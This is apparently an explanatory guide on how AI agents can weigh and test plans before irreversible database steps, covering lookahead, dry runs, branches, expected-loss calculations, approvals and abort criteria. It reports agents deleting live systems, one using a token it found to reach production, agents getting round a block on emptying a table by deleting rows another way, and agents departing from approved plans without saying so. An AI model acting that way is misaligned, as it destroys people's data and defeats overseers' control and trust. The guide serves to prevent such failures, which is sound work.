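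The reward is highest, at zero, when the two are equal. A prediction loses reward if it obscures the evidence for the recorded action or makes that action look more obvious than it was.

### One round of simulated lookahead

Suppose the WebShop agent has to buy a blue, medium, slim-fit men's shirt for less than $50. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, each step of the task goes through one round of lookahead:

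1. **Propose.** The agent's model receives the current page and a list of possible actions, and picks the five most promising, such as opening a product's page or searching again.
2. **Predict.** The world model writes the page that each action would lead to.
3. **Choose.** The agent's model compares the five actions and their predicted pages, and picks the one that would best advance the task.
4. **Act.** The program carries out that action in the shop, and the resulting page becomes the start of the next round.

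Proposing and choosing take one model call each, and predicting takes one call per action. A round with K actions therefore needs K + 2 calls, compared with one in the ordinary loop, so five actions need seven calls. Whether the extra calls are worth it depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

In this version, the model compares the options directly instead of giving each a separate numerical score. R-WoM also ranks predicted outcomes against each other, because Mei and colleagues found that scoring them separately often failed to distinguish between several plausible ones.

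The agent running Qwen3-8B bought the right product in 14.5% of WebShop tasks without lookahead and in 25.5% with lookahead and the new world model. The GPT-4o agent rose from 19.0% to 26.5%. A world model trained in the usual way produced most of this gain, bringing the two agents to 24.0% and 26.0%. On 200 tasks, the new training accounts for three more correct purchases with Qwen3-8B and one more with GPT-4o.

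The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the predictions from the benefit of reconsidering actions. The agents with lookahead proposed five actions and then reconsidered them, and they might have improved by doing this without predictions.

Lookahead of this kind works best over a few steps. The usual world model predicted the next WebShop page exactly 79% of the time. If its errors were independent, five predictions in a row would all be exact only about 31% of the time. Many of the errors would be harmless, but a database cutover can easily have more than five steps, so a prediction of its final state would be unreliable.

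### Simulators that are too easy

Huang and colleagues also used world models to test agents on TextWorld, a text adventure game. The smallest agent, Qwen3-0.6B, seemed to solve 85 of 200 games inside the usual world model but failed all 85 in the real game. The new training still produced 19 false successes. The world models had left out obstacles or produced text that looked like success.

This kind of error is especially dangerous before an irreversible step. A simulated database that never runs out of disk space will make a plan look safe even if it would fail halfway through on the real database. Like a judge model, a world model can also be wrong because the agent gave it a false description of the system.

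A world model has few records of deleted databases to learn from, so it is likely to be least reliable for the actions that matter most. It seems reasonable to use its predictions to find objections to a plan, but not to approve one.

### Planning with simulated tools

Calling software tools resembles database work more than shopping does. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) tested lookahead on 24 tasks that needed tools from two or three servers. One version of the agent used the ordinary loop. The others first worked through the task with simulated results, settled on a complete plan and then ran it on the real tools.

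With gpt-oss-120b as the planner, every version with simulation scored higher for filling in the tools' parameters. In the version with the best overall score, the parameter score rose from 31.3 to 61.0 out of 100, but the score for fulfilling the task fell from 46.8 to 32.8.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger planner, simulation lowered the overall score from 56.6 for the ordinary agent to 52.1 for the best version with simulation. When Ganapavarapu and Patel added a measure that rewards fewer calls and fewer failed calls, all but one of the versions with simulation scored higher than the ordinary agent. Whether simulation helps therefore depends on how much one values avoiding unnecessary calls.

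The ordinary agent running Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 real tool calls per task, and about 16% of them failed, but it could learn from each result. The versions with simulation averaged one to eight calls. Ganapavarapu and Patel left out the step that revises a plan when a real call fails, because revisions were expensive. Some of the drop in success may therefore come from following a fixed plan rather than from poor predictions.

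Before an irreversible step, making fewer real calls could be worth some loss of success, since each call could do harm. This experiment can't show whether it is, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left tools that write or destroy data to future work.

### Misuse of an exact simulator

Better predictions won't help if the agent doesn't use them well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake, controlling a robot arm and playing Sokoban. At each step, an agent could either act in the real environment or first try the action in a clone of it. The clone showed exactly what would happen, so any failure came from how the agent used it.

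Six of the nine models had a lower average success rate when the simulator was available. Llama 4 Maverick's fell the most, from 35% to 27%. One model's average didn't change, while GPT-5-mini's rose by two points and GPT-5's by one.

In the agent tasks, the models used the clone at least once in between 7% and nearly 100% of cases. In separate tests, the models answered questions about images and the simulator was a video generator. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Overall, Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions they obtained.

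Using the simulator more often did not improve results. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every agent task and still had the largest drop in performance. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, the average success rate fell further on all four kinds of task. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to test only the action or answer they already favoured, and a plausible simulation of a wrong guess can make a model more confident in it.

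Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several possibilities and compare them. The shopping experiment did something similar: the surrounding program made the agent propose five actions and choose between their predicted results. That setup may explain why lookahead helped there, although the two studies also used different tasks, models and simulators. Until there is better evidence, the program that runs the agent should probably both decide when to simulate and present the alternatives side by side.

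The models in this study came out in 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, which might mean stronger models use simulation better. In their June 2026 survey, Li and colleagues still treat integrating predictions into agents' decisions as an open problem.

### Dry runs

In a dry run, a tool lists the changes it would make without making them. Terraform, which the DataTalks.Club agent used to delete the course platform, has a command for this. The command compares Terraform's inventory with the requested configuration and lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete.

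A dry run lists the planned changes using the same program that would make them, so no language model has to guess what they would be. At DataTalks.Club, a dry run of the deletion would have listed the platform's servers and database, because the old inventory file included them. The dry run would have prevented their deletion only if Grigorev or the agent had noticed that the list contained more than the duplicates.

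Databases have similar features. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows how the database would carry out a statement and estimates how many rows are involved. The estimate can be far off, so counting the rows that match the filter is safer before a deletion. Neither method counts rows in linked tables that the database would delete automatically. The agent also has to know exactly what a test command does. EXPLAIN ANALYZE executes the statement to measure it, so using it on a deletion deletes the rows.

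A dry run can also go out of date. If an engineer adds a server after Terraform lists its planned changes, the real run might affect that server too. Terraform can save the list and later make exactly those changes, but it won't apply the list if its inventory has changed since. If a tool lacks this feature, the agent should repeat the dry run just before acting and compare the two lists.

### Running a change and cancelling it

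Running the statements in a transaction and then rolling it back shows what happens when they execute, which a dry run can't show. The database carries out the statements, then undoes them all together.

To test the shop's plan to delete 10,000 unused accounts, the agent opens a transaction and runs the deletion. The database returns the number of deleted rows. If it is 41,000, the filter is wrong. The agent can also count the remaining orders to check whether the deletion removed any. It then cancels the transaction, so other users never see the accounts missing.

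The test still runs on the live database. An open transaction locks the rows it has changed, so a customer who tries to update one of those accounts has to wait. A long test could stall part of the shop. If a statement makes the database contact an outside program, cancelling the transaction doesn't undo that contact. On MySQL and MariaDB, deleting a table can't be cancelled at all, as the scripted mistakes showed. And if the agent commits the transaction by mistake, the deletion takes effect.

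Transactions are also awkward for comparing plans. An agent can set a savepoint, which is a marker inside a transaction, then run one plan, return to the marker and run the next. But it can't keep both results to examine side by side. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) note in *BranchBench* that leaving a transaction open for long also forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would normally clear away. They found transactions fast and lightweight, but suitable for only two of the five kinds of agent work they tested.

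### How a database branch works

A database branch is an isolated, writable copy on which the agent can run a whole plan. A full copy of a large database can take hours and as much disk space as the original. A branch avoids most of that time and space by sharing storage with the original.

A database keeps its data in small blocks. When someone creates a branch using copy-on-write, the system makes a new set of pointers to the existing blocks instead of copying them. If a plan then changes a row on the branch, the system writes a new version of the block containing that row and points the branch to it. The original database still points to the old block.

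Suppose the shop's database is 500 GB and each of five plans rewrites 2 GB. Five full copies would need 2,500 GB, while five branches would need about 10 GB beyond the original. The saving shrinks when changes are scattered. Some systems copy a whole block of up to 64 KB when any part of it changes, so changing one short row in each of a million 64 KB blocks would add about 64 GB.

Database companies have built branches in different ways, and each design slows down something else:

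- **Xata and TigerData** copy blocks underneath the database, which doesn't need to know about the branches. But the system has to start a new database server for each branch.
- **Neon** keeps a log of every change. A branch starts from a chosen point in the log, and Neon rebuilds the data from the log when a program reads it. Reads can be slow when the data isn't already in memory.
- **Dolt** stores data in a tree, much as Git stores versions of files. A branch is a new pointer to the top of the tree, so Dolt can create, compare and merge branches easily. But programs have to follow the tree to read the data.

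PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database quickly on some file systems, but it has to close every connection to the original first, which would cause a brief outage on a live shop.

Ang and colleagues give an example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a customer database. The agent creates a branch and adds an empty column for the tier. It creates a second branch from the first and fills in the column, but a test shows that almost every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent then creates a third branch from the first, rather than repairing the second, and tries different thresholds. When the tests pass, it keeps the third branch and deletes the second.

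### Branches under heavy use

Ang and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether existing systems could support agents that create hundreds or thousands of branches. The five workloads included software development, data cleaning and finding the transaction that caused a fault. No system completed all five within the two-hour limit for each. In a May 2026 post, DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the benchmark, concluded that branchable databases weren't yet ready for such agents.

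Xata and TigerData didn't run reliably enough for firm conclusions, so the main comparison is between Neon and Dolt. Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Some of that gap was network delay, because the researchers used Neon's online service but ran Dolt on a machine they controlled. But Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

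Neither system completed the 1,000 planned steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that keeps expanding the most promising states in a growing tree. Neon completed 33 before reaching its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt completed 170 before the two hours ran out, or about one every 42 seconds. Neon calls its branch limit soft, and either company may have improved its system since the experiments in March 2026.

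These limits matter much less to an agent comparing plans for one pivotal step. Five plans need five branches, or perhaps ten if the agent tests some in stages. Neon's limit of 20 would be enough, and waiting for each branch would hardly matter when a full copy takes hours.

However, the slow reads make a branch unreliable for timing a plan. If a plan takes an hour there, the branch may be the cause. Engineers who need to know how long a step will take should time it on a full copy with similar hardware.

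The benchmark also had no other users on the database, so it doesn't show whether testing on a branch would slow down a live shop. Ang and colleagues list preventing this kind of interference among the things agents need from a branchable database. Until engineers have checked for slowdowns on their own system, they should run large tests when the shop is quiet.

### What a copy leaves out

A plan can succeed on a perfect copy of the data and still fail in use. At the bank TSB, a test on a copy of the data would have confirmed that the data was correct without revealing that the new platform would fail when customers started using it. Engineers can send artificial traffic to a copy, but they have to guess what real customers will do.

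Outside services are also hard to copy. A shop relies on a payment company, an email provider and perhaps a warehouse, and a branch of its database contains none of them. Engineers usually connect the copy to imitation services so that tests don't charge real customers, but the imitations return only the replies their developers thought of.

Copying the data doesn't restrict the agent's access. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found the token that let it delete the live volume. An agent that tests a plan on a branch should therefore have a login that works only there and no route to the live database or the email provider.

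A branch also starts to go out of date immediately. If orders arrive at 20 a minute, a branch made at 9 a.m. is missing 9,600 orders by 5 p.m., and one of those might contain a value that breaks the plan. The agent can reduce this risk by making a new branch and repeating the test shortly before the real step.

The agent usually can't replace the live database with a successful branch, because that would discard any orders that arrived after the branch was created. It has to run the same statements again on the live data, but the branch can make that run safer by providing results to compare against. If the deletion removed 10,000 accounts and no orders on the branch, the agent can run it on the live database inside a transaction and commit only if it again removes about 10,000 accounts and no orders.

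## Choosing a plan and committing to it: a database cutover worked through

After the agent has rated and tested its plans, someone has to choose one. The online shop's cutover shows how the ratings combine. The amounts and probabilities are invented, and a real shop would have to use its own.

Suppose the agent has drawn up four plans:

- *Delete at once.* The engineers switch every program to the new database in one night and delete the old database straight away.
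- *Keep a way back.* They switch in one night but leave reverse replication running, so the old database stays up to date.
- *Move in phases.* They do the same with a small first group of customers, then with everyone else.
- *Rehearse first.* They practise the switch on a copy of the shop, then carry out the plan that keeps a way back.

A serious fault after the switch would cost the shop about $30,000 if the engineers can roll back to the old database, and about $2 million if they can't. Let p be the chance of such a fault and r the chance that the rollback works. Then:

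expected loss = direct cost + p × [r × $30,000 + (1 − r) × $2,000,000]

The direct cost counts in full because the shop pays it whether or not anything goes wrong.

Deleting at once costs only $5,000 and has a 4% chance of a serious fault. Since it leaves nothing to roll back to, r is 0 and the expected loss is $5,000 + 0.04 × $2,000,000 = $85,000.

Keeping the ability to roll back costs $15,000. The chance of a serious fault rises to 5%, since reverse replication is one more program that can go wrong, but the rollback works nine times out of ten. A serious fault therefore costs 0.9 × $30,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $227,000 on average. Five percent of that is $11,350, and adding the $15,000 brings the expected loss to $26,350.

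The phased move has the same p and r but costs $40,000, because the engineers have to run two live systems side by side. 80% of faults appear while only the first group has moved, and each of these causes 5% of the full loss. The other 20% each cause the full loss. The average fault therefore causes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 24% of the full loss, so the expected loss is $40,000 + 0.24 × $11,350 = $42,724.

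The rehearsal costs $8,000 and removes 60% of the faults, leaving 40% of the $11,350, or $4,540. With the $15,000 for the switch, the total is $27,540.

| Plan | Direct cost | Chance of a serious fault | Chance that rollback works | Expected loss | Chance of losing the full $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | $5,000 | 4% | 0% | $85,000 | 4% |
| Keep a way back | $15,000 | 5% | 90% | $26,350 | 0.5% |
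| Move in phases | $40,000 | 5% | 90% | $42,724 | 0.1% |
| Rehearse first | $23,000 | 2% | 90% | $27,540 | 0.2% |

The plan with the lowest direct cost has by far the highest expected loss. But it is less likely to go wrong than the plan that preserves the option to roll back, so an agent that compared the two only on direct cost and chance of success would choose it.

### How firm the ranking is

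Keeping a way back has an expected cost $1,190 lower than rehearsing first, but that difference is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates. The rehearsal costs $8,000 and saves an expected 0.6 × p × $227,000, where p is the chance of a fault, so it pays for itself once p exceeds about 5.9%. Nobody can distinguish a 5% chance of a fault from a 6% chance before a cutover that the shop will do only once.

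The result depends even more on r. If the rollback works only half the time, the expected loss of keeping a way back rises to $65,750, compared with $43,300 for rehearsing first and $52,180 for the phased move, so keeping a way back drops from first to third. Rehearsing first has the lowest expected loss once r falls below about 88%. Given GitLab's experience with untested backups, 90% is probably optimistic for a rollback that nobody has tried.

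Deleting the old database at once still ranks last in all of these cases. If both plans had the same chance of a fault, deleting at once would beat keeping a way back only if that chance were below about 0.56%, or 1 in 180. The calculation is therefore strong evidence for keeping the old database, but very weak evidence about whether to rehearse.

More arithmetic on the same guesses won't separate two plans this close, so it helps to look for what the estimates leave out. The $27,540 expected loss for rehearsing first reflects only the benefit of removing faults, but the engineers could also practise the rollback during the rehearsal. If that raised r from 90% to 95%, the expected loss would fall to $25,570, slightly below that of keeping a way back. The practice could also show that the rollback doesn't work at all.

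The choice also depends on the size of the business. A 1% chance of losing $2 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $20,000. A large retailer can reasonably treat the two as equal, but a small shop that $2 million would bankrupt can't. For the small shop, paying another $1,190 to cut the chance of ruin from 0.5% to 0.2% looks worthwhile. The phased move would cut it to 0.1%, but would cost another $15,184.

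The engineers in this example therefore rehearse first and include the rollback.

### Why an average can pick the wrong plan

Agents often rate plans with scores instead of money. Suppose an agent gives two of the plans scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is best:

| | Reversibility | Success | Speed | Cost | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Keep a way back | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3 |

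Deleting at once gets the highest average score, because its high scores for speed and cost make up for its low score for reversibility. Giving reversibility more weight can fix this case: if the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, keeping a way back scores highest once reversibility has more than about 31% of the weight. But then the choice depends on a weight that somebody picked, perhaps after seeing which plan it favoured.

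Averaging also ignores how the criteria interact. Reversibility matters only because the plan might fail, and without it a failure does the most harm. The formula for expected loss therefore multiplies the chance of a fault by the chance of a failed rollback, whereas an average adds them as if each mattered on its own.

Ranking the plans by their lowest score favors keeping a way back. POLAR, the scoring system that rejects plans containing a step that can't be undone, also takes a minimum, but only across the reversibility scores of a plan's steps. Taking the minimum across different criteria is riskier, because a plan that scored 5 on everything except a 2 for speed would lose to keeping a way back, even if nobody were in a hurry.

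A cautious agent might instead compare the plans' worst outcomes in dollars and choose the least bad. Here, that means deleting at once. Under every plan, the worst outcome is a serious fault with no working rollback, which costs $2 million plus the plan's direct cost. Deleting at once has the lowest direct cost, so its worst case is $2,005,000, compared with $2,015,000 for keeping a way back. But unlike expected loss, this comparison leaves out probability, and the worst outcome is eight times as likely if the agent deletes at once.

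Expected loss is the best of these rules when the agent's estimates are roughly right. The argument for a cruder rule is that those estimates may be badly wrong.

### A veto on irreversible plans

A program could refuse any plan that nobody can undo. This would have stopped the three well-known database deletions if the program had classified them correctly.

The argument for a veto is strongest where the agent's beliefs are least reliable. If the agent's estimate of p is one percentage point too low, the agent understates the expected loss from deleting at once by $20,000, but the expected loss from keeping a way back by only $2,270. The PocketOS agent would presumably have made a larger error by putting the chance of a disaster near zero, and a calculation based on that estimate would have approved the deletion. A veto doesn't use the estimate. It needs only a correct label for the action,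 which someone can write in advance and a program can enforce.

Some necessary work is irreversible. A customer may have a legal right to have their data deleted, and a deletion that the shop could reverse at any time wouldn't satisfy the request. The shop also can't cancel a payment once it settles or unsend an email once the customer has read it. Customers also ask for returns and exchanges, which POLAR often refused as irreversible.

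Even the cautious cutover plans end with an irreversible step, because the shop eventually stops the reverse replication and deletes the old database. If that step were never allowed, the shop would have to pay for two databases forever. Delaying it a week is still worthwhile, because by then the new database will have handled about 200,000 orders.

Refusing to act can also do permanent damage. If the old database's disk fills up on Thursday, the shop loses orders from then on. If an agent finds an intruder copying customer records and waits for a reversible plan, the intruder can copy more records in the meantime, and the agent can't undo that.

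A veto may also push an agent into a worse method. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, some agents that were blocked from emptying a table deleted its rows with an ordinary command instead.

It seems best to limit the veto to what the agent may do on its own. If a reversible plan would do the same job, the program rejects the irreversible one. If none would, it refers the decision to a person. For the shop, this rules out immediate deletion with no downside, because a cheaper reversible plan exists. For a customer's deletion request, someone has to spend a few minutes on the decision.

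### The value of waiting

Two papers from 1974 explain why a plain comparison of expected values can favour an irreversible step too much. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when its value would become clearer later. If the owners preserve it now, they can still develop it next year, but they can't do the reverse. Arrow and Fisher showed that a calculation using only today's expected benefits makes development look better than it is, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. The plain calculation leaves out option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more.

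Suppose an irreversible step has a 95% chance of gaining a company $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing it $1.5 million. In thousands of dollars:

value of committing now = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 20

This is positive, so an agent that compares only "act" and "never act" would go ahead. But suppose the company can wait for a test that costs 10 and shows for certain which case it is in. It then acts only if the test comes out well:

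value of waiting = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 − 10 = 85

The test is worth up to 75, the difference between 95 and 20, because it removes a 5% chance of losing 1,500. The agent would have missed this if its list of plans hadn't included waiting.

Few tests are decisive, but even a poor one can be worth running. A test that never raised a false alarm would justify its cost of 10 if it caught 14% of the bad cases. If it caught 60% of the bad cases but wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, waiting would still be worth 45.5.

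The shop's rehearsal is an imperfect test of this kind, and it costs $8,000. If the engineers planned to delete the old database at once, the rehearsal would save 60% of an $80,000 expected fault cost, or $48,000, so skipping it would be reckless. With reverse replication, it saves only $6,810, which is less than it costs. Information beforehand is worth less when the engineers can go back, because they can find faults by running the new system.

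An agent gains nothing by pausing for a day if it doesn't run a test, ask a question or receive new data in that time. Information also has no value if no possible result would change the decision. If the worst outcome in the example were a gain of 5 rather than a loss of 1,500, the company should act whatever the test might show. In other cases the information has some value, but waiting for it costs more. The company shouldn't pay 80 for a test worth at most 75, and it shouldn't wait until the opportunity or the old system is gone.

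A request to "wait for more certainty" should specify what information the agent is waiting for, when it will arrive, and which result would stop the plan.

### OpenAI's rules on irreversible actions

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition). The models should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. They should also prefer changes they can reverse themselves to changes the user would have to reverse. Reversibility Classes similarly separates effects the agent can repair from those that need outside help.

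Before an irreversible step, a model should plan for the step failing or for someone shutting the model down partway through. OpenAI suggests that the model back up the current state, complete a successful dry run, record what it has done and how to reverse it, and make its work easy for people to monitor. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails. The model offers to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

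OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these rules as considerations that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly and effectively, so they don't amount to a veto. That is closer in spirit to expected loss than to a minimum score. But the rules don't specify amounts or weights, so two models could both follow them and still choose different cutover plans.

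The 2025 edition also told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflicted. Inaction is usually safe before a cutover begins, but halfway through, while the shop isn't accepting orders, it keeps the shop closed.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the rule on side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. A user can now override it with an explicit instruction, whereas it used to be a root-level rule that neither users nor developers could override.

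In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi regrets the change but adds that, according to the AI model Opus, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The new level has a reasonable purpose, since somebody has to be able to authorise a deletion. But it also lets a hurried user switch off the protection in one sentence, so a company shouldn't rely on that protection alone to safeguard a live database.

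According to thezvi, the new edition still has a root-level rule that models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. A similar habit might have helped at PocketOS. The new edition also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, which seems to cover an agent that is blocked from emptying a table and deletes its rows instead.

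All of this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to the company, current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition. The shop's engineers should therefore put the important limits into the program that runs the agent.

### What the approver sees

Grigorev approved the command that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform because the agent's reasoning looked logical to him. An approval request should therefore give the approver facts to check rather than a persuasive argument.

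How good a plan looks is a poor guide to whether it will work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* used a judge model to score agents' plans for household tasks in a text game. The correlation between scores and outcomes was never stronger than 0.181, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With one model, the agent succeeded in 64% of tasks with the highest-scoring plans and 91% with lower-scoring plans, which it carried out differently.

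A one-page request for the shop might contain the following. The rehearsal is over, so the chance of a fault is 2% and the chance that rollback works is 95%.

| What the approver needs | The shop's cutover |
|---|---|
| The action | At 3 a.m. on Sunday, the shop pauses orders and moves every program to the new database |
| What it affects | All customers and every new order; the names of both live servers and their current order counts appear here |
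| The main alternative | Moving in phases, which would cost about $23,000 more in expectation |
| What could go wrong | A 2% chance of a serious fault; in 1 of 20 such cases, rollback also fails and the shop loses about $2 million |
| What nobody has checked | Whether the rollback works under a full day's orders |
| The way back | Reverse replication, which the engineers tested on Friday and will run until 3 a.m. the following Sunday |
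| Who can stop it | Either of two named engineers, without the agent's help |

The row on what nobody has checked is probably the most useful. Judging from the three deletions, agents tend to leave it out unless someone requires it. An approver who sees what is unchecked can ask for a test or knowingly accept the risk.

The request should also include the second-best plan, because someone who sees a single plan can only accept or refuse it, and refusing feels like holding up the work.

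The agent shouldn't ask for approval of every command. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. It recommends that the agent and the user agree in advance on a scope: the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when the agent has to stop and ask. The scope also includes a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. In OpenAI's business trip example, before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to complete the bookings.

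A scope for the cutover could let the agent copy data and run tests freely, and require approval only for the switch and for the later deletion of the old database. The approval would cover only the exact commands in the request, on that night. If the agent found a way to do the same thing that it thought was cleaner, it would have to ask again.

### Checking again just before the switch

The facts behind an approval can change before the agent acts. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's new edition in which a user lets an agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details have changed since last month, the agent must stop, because fraudsters often begin by asking for payments to a new account. The invoice is still within the limit, but the user gave permission assuming the money would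 go to the same account.

The cutover has similar assumptions behind it. At 2:50 a.m., ten minutes before the pause, the program that runs the agent could check that:

- both connections lead to the servers named in the request;
- the new database is no more than a few seconds behind the old one;
- a test record written to the new database appears in the old one, so the way back works;
- nobody has changed either database's structure or permissions since the rehearsal;
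- last night's backup finished, and the engineers have restored a recent one;
- both of the named engineers are awake and have answered a message.

If any check fails, the switch doesn't happen that night. Postponing it by a week may cost the shop a little, but going ahead without reverse replication would mean carrying out a different plan from the one approved. With a 2% chance of a fault and no rollback, the expected cost of faults would be $40,000 instead of $2,570.

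### Abort criteria and the last moment for rollback

Before they begin, the engineers write down abort criteria, which are the conditions under which they will give up on the plan. They do this because people are reluctant to abandon work they have already done, and because the shop takes another 20 orders during every minute of discussion. TSB recognised the scale of its problems too late to go back easily.

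Useful criteria have a number and a response. The shop might use these:

| When | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| During the pause | The two databases have different order totals | Stay on the old database |
| During the pause | The pause has lasted 20 minutes | Stay on the old database |
| After orders resume | More than 2% of card payments fail for five minutes, against 0.5% normally | Roll back |
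| After orders resume | New orders take more than a minute to reach the old database | Pause orders until the copying works again, or roll back |

The last condition is easy to overlook because customers notice nothing when the reverse copying stops. But the engineers are losing the ability to return to the old database, so a plan that they and the approver rated as reversible is becoming irreversible.

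A low threshold for rolling back isn't automatically safer. A rollback costs about $30,000 in this example, so the shop can't afford one for every odd reading. The right threshold depends on how much longer a rollback will be possible. Suppose the engineers are about to turn off reverse replication and suspect a hidden fault that would then cost $2 million. If they are sure the rollback would work, it is worth $30,000 once the chance of such a fault exceeds 1.5%. Early in the week, if the suspected fault isn't doing damage in the meantime, they can investigate a weak suspicion for longer because they can still roll back the next day.

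The engineers have two deadlines for rolling back, one when orders resume on Sunday and the other when the reverse copying stops a week later. They have to count backwards from each to find the latest time they can start. If the rehearsed rollback took 25 minutes, they must start by 2:35 a.m. on the second Sunday to meet the later deadline, assuming nothing goes wrong and everyone agrees at once.

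A sensible shop would set its own deadline for the Friday afternoon before, when its staff are at work. If the engineers still had doubts by then, they could pay to keep the reverse copying running for another week and decide after seeing another 200,000 orders.

### Whether the agent follows its own plan

Approving a plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, which appeared in September 2026, measured how often this happens. In one setup, three models wrote a plan, received it as part of their instructions and then worked in the ordinary agent loop. A program checked whether they had carried out every step it could recognise, and in the declared order. Extra actions between steps were allowed, but one missing or misplaced step counted as a departure from the plan.

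The models kept to their plans in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, the household text game, and in 28–45% on Mind2Web, a set of website tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, they did so in 12–25%. They kept to their plans more often on WebArena, though the paper gives conflicting figures for it.

The agents were much less likely to follow longer plans, and a cutover plan can easily have a dozen steps. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

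These percentages are approximate. On a sample of 100 runs, the checking program agreed only modestly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35). A departure from the plan can also be sensible if the agent has learned something since writing it. But if an agent skips the step that starts reverse replication in a cutover, it has removed the option to roll back and hasn't told the person who approved the plan.

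The researchers then had a program control the order of work, giving the model one part of the plan at a time. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% with a method that carries out several whole plans and keeps the best result. An agent could do that on database branches but not on the live database. When it carried out only one plan, the same model reached 56% by following a fixed plan, 63% by revising the plan after each step, and 84% when the program split the task into smaller goals. On SWE-bench Verified, the best method raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 36% to 44%. With another model, Qwen3.6, following a fixed plan on ALFWorld made almost no difference (54% to 55%).

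For the shop, the main benefit of such a program is control. It can block the switch until reverse replication is running and check the abort criteria, so neither depends on the model remembering the plan. If the agent tries to change the plan, the program can pause until the change is approved. This is slower than letting the agent improvise, but a rehearsed switch shouldn't need much improvisation.

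The agent also needs enough turns to finish. On ALFWorld, agents with fixed plans completed every step within their turn limit in only 54–73% of tasks, and agents whose tasks were split into smaller goals did so in 30–41%. An agent that reaches its limit during the pause could leave the shop closed with its programs pointing at two different databases.

The engineers should therefore set aside part of the limit for a rollback and make sure the rollback can run without the agent. If the agent stops responding during the pause, the program can point everything at the old database and resume orders there, as long as the new one hasn't accepted any.

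## When comparing plans is worth its cost

A long comparison makes sense before the shop's cutover because a bad choice could cost $2 million. Most of an agent's steps have far less at stake, and comparing plans before every one would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

### The break-even test

Suppose an agent has a first plan for a step and can either carry it out or compare it with other plans first. The better choice depends on six quantities:

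- **p** is the chance that the first plan is bad.
- **d** is the chance that the comparison catches a bad plan and finds a better one.
- **L** is the loss that the agent avoids by switching to the better plan.
- **C** is the cost of comparing, including people's time.
- **f** is the chance that the comparison rejects a good plan.
- **F** is the cost of rejecting a good plan, such as a delay.

Take an agent that is about to delete a storage volume it believes nobody uses. Let p be 2%, d 50%, L $500,000, C $50, f 10% and F $2,000. There are four possible cases, and the comparison changes the result in only two of them:

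| First plan | What the comparison does | Probability | Effect, before the cost of comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Finds a better plan | p × d = 1% | Saves $500,000 |
| Bad | Misses the problem | p × (1 − d) = 1% | None |
| Good | Keeps the plan | (1 − p) × (1 − f) = 88.2% | None |
| Good | Rejects the plan | (1 − p) × f = 9.8% | Costs $2,000 |

On average, the comparison gains 1% of $500,000, or $5,000. It costs $50 to run and another $196 in wrongly rejected plans. In general, comparing is worthwhile when:

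p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × F

Here that is $5,000 against $246. Setting the two sides equal gives the lowest p at which comparing pays:

p = (C + f × F) / (d × L + f × F) = $250 / $250,200 ≈ 0.1%

So the agent should compare plans even if its first plan for such a deletion would be bad only about once in 1,000 times.

If the agent is instead overwriting a temporary file that would cost $20 to recreate, the average gain is 20 cents, which doesn't justify the $246 total cost. Even if the comparison cost only 5 cents to run and a wrong rejection cost only $2, the total would be 24.6 cents, still slightly more than the gain.

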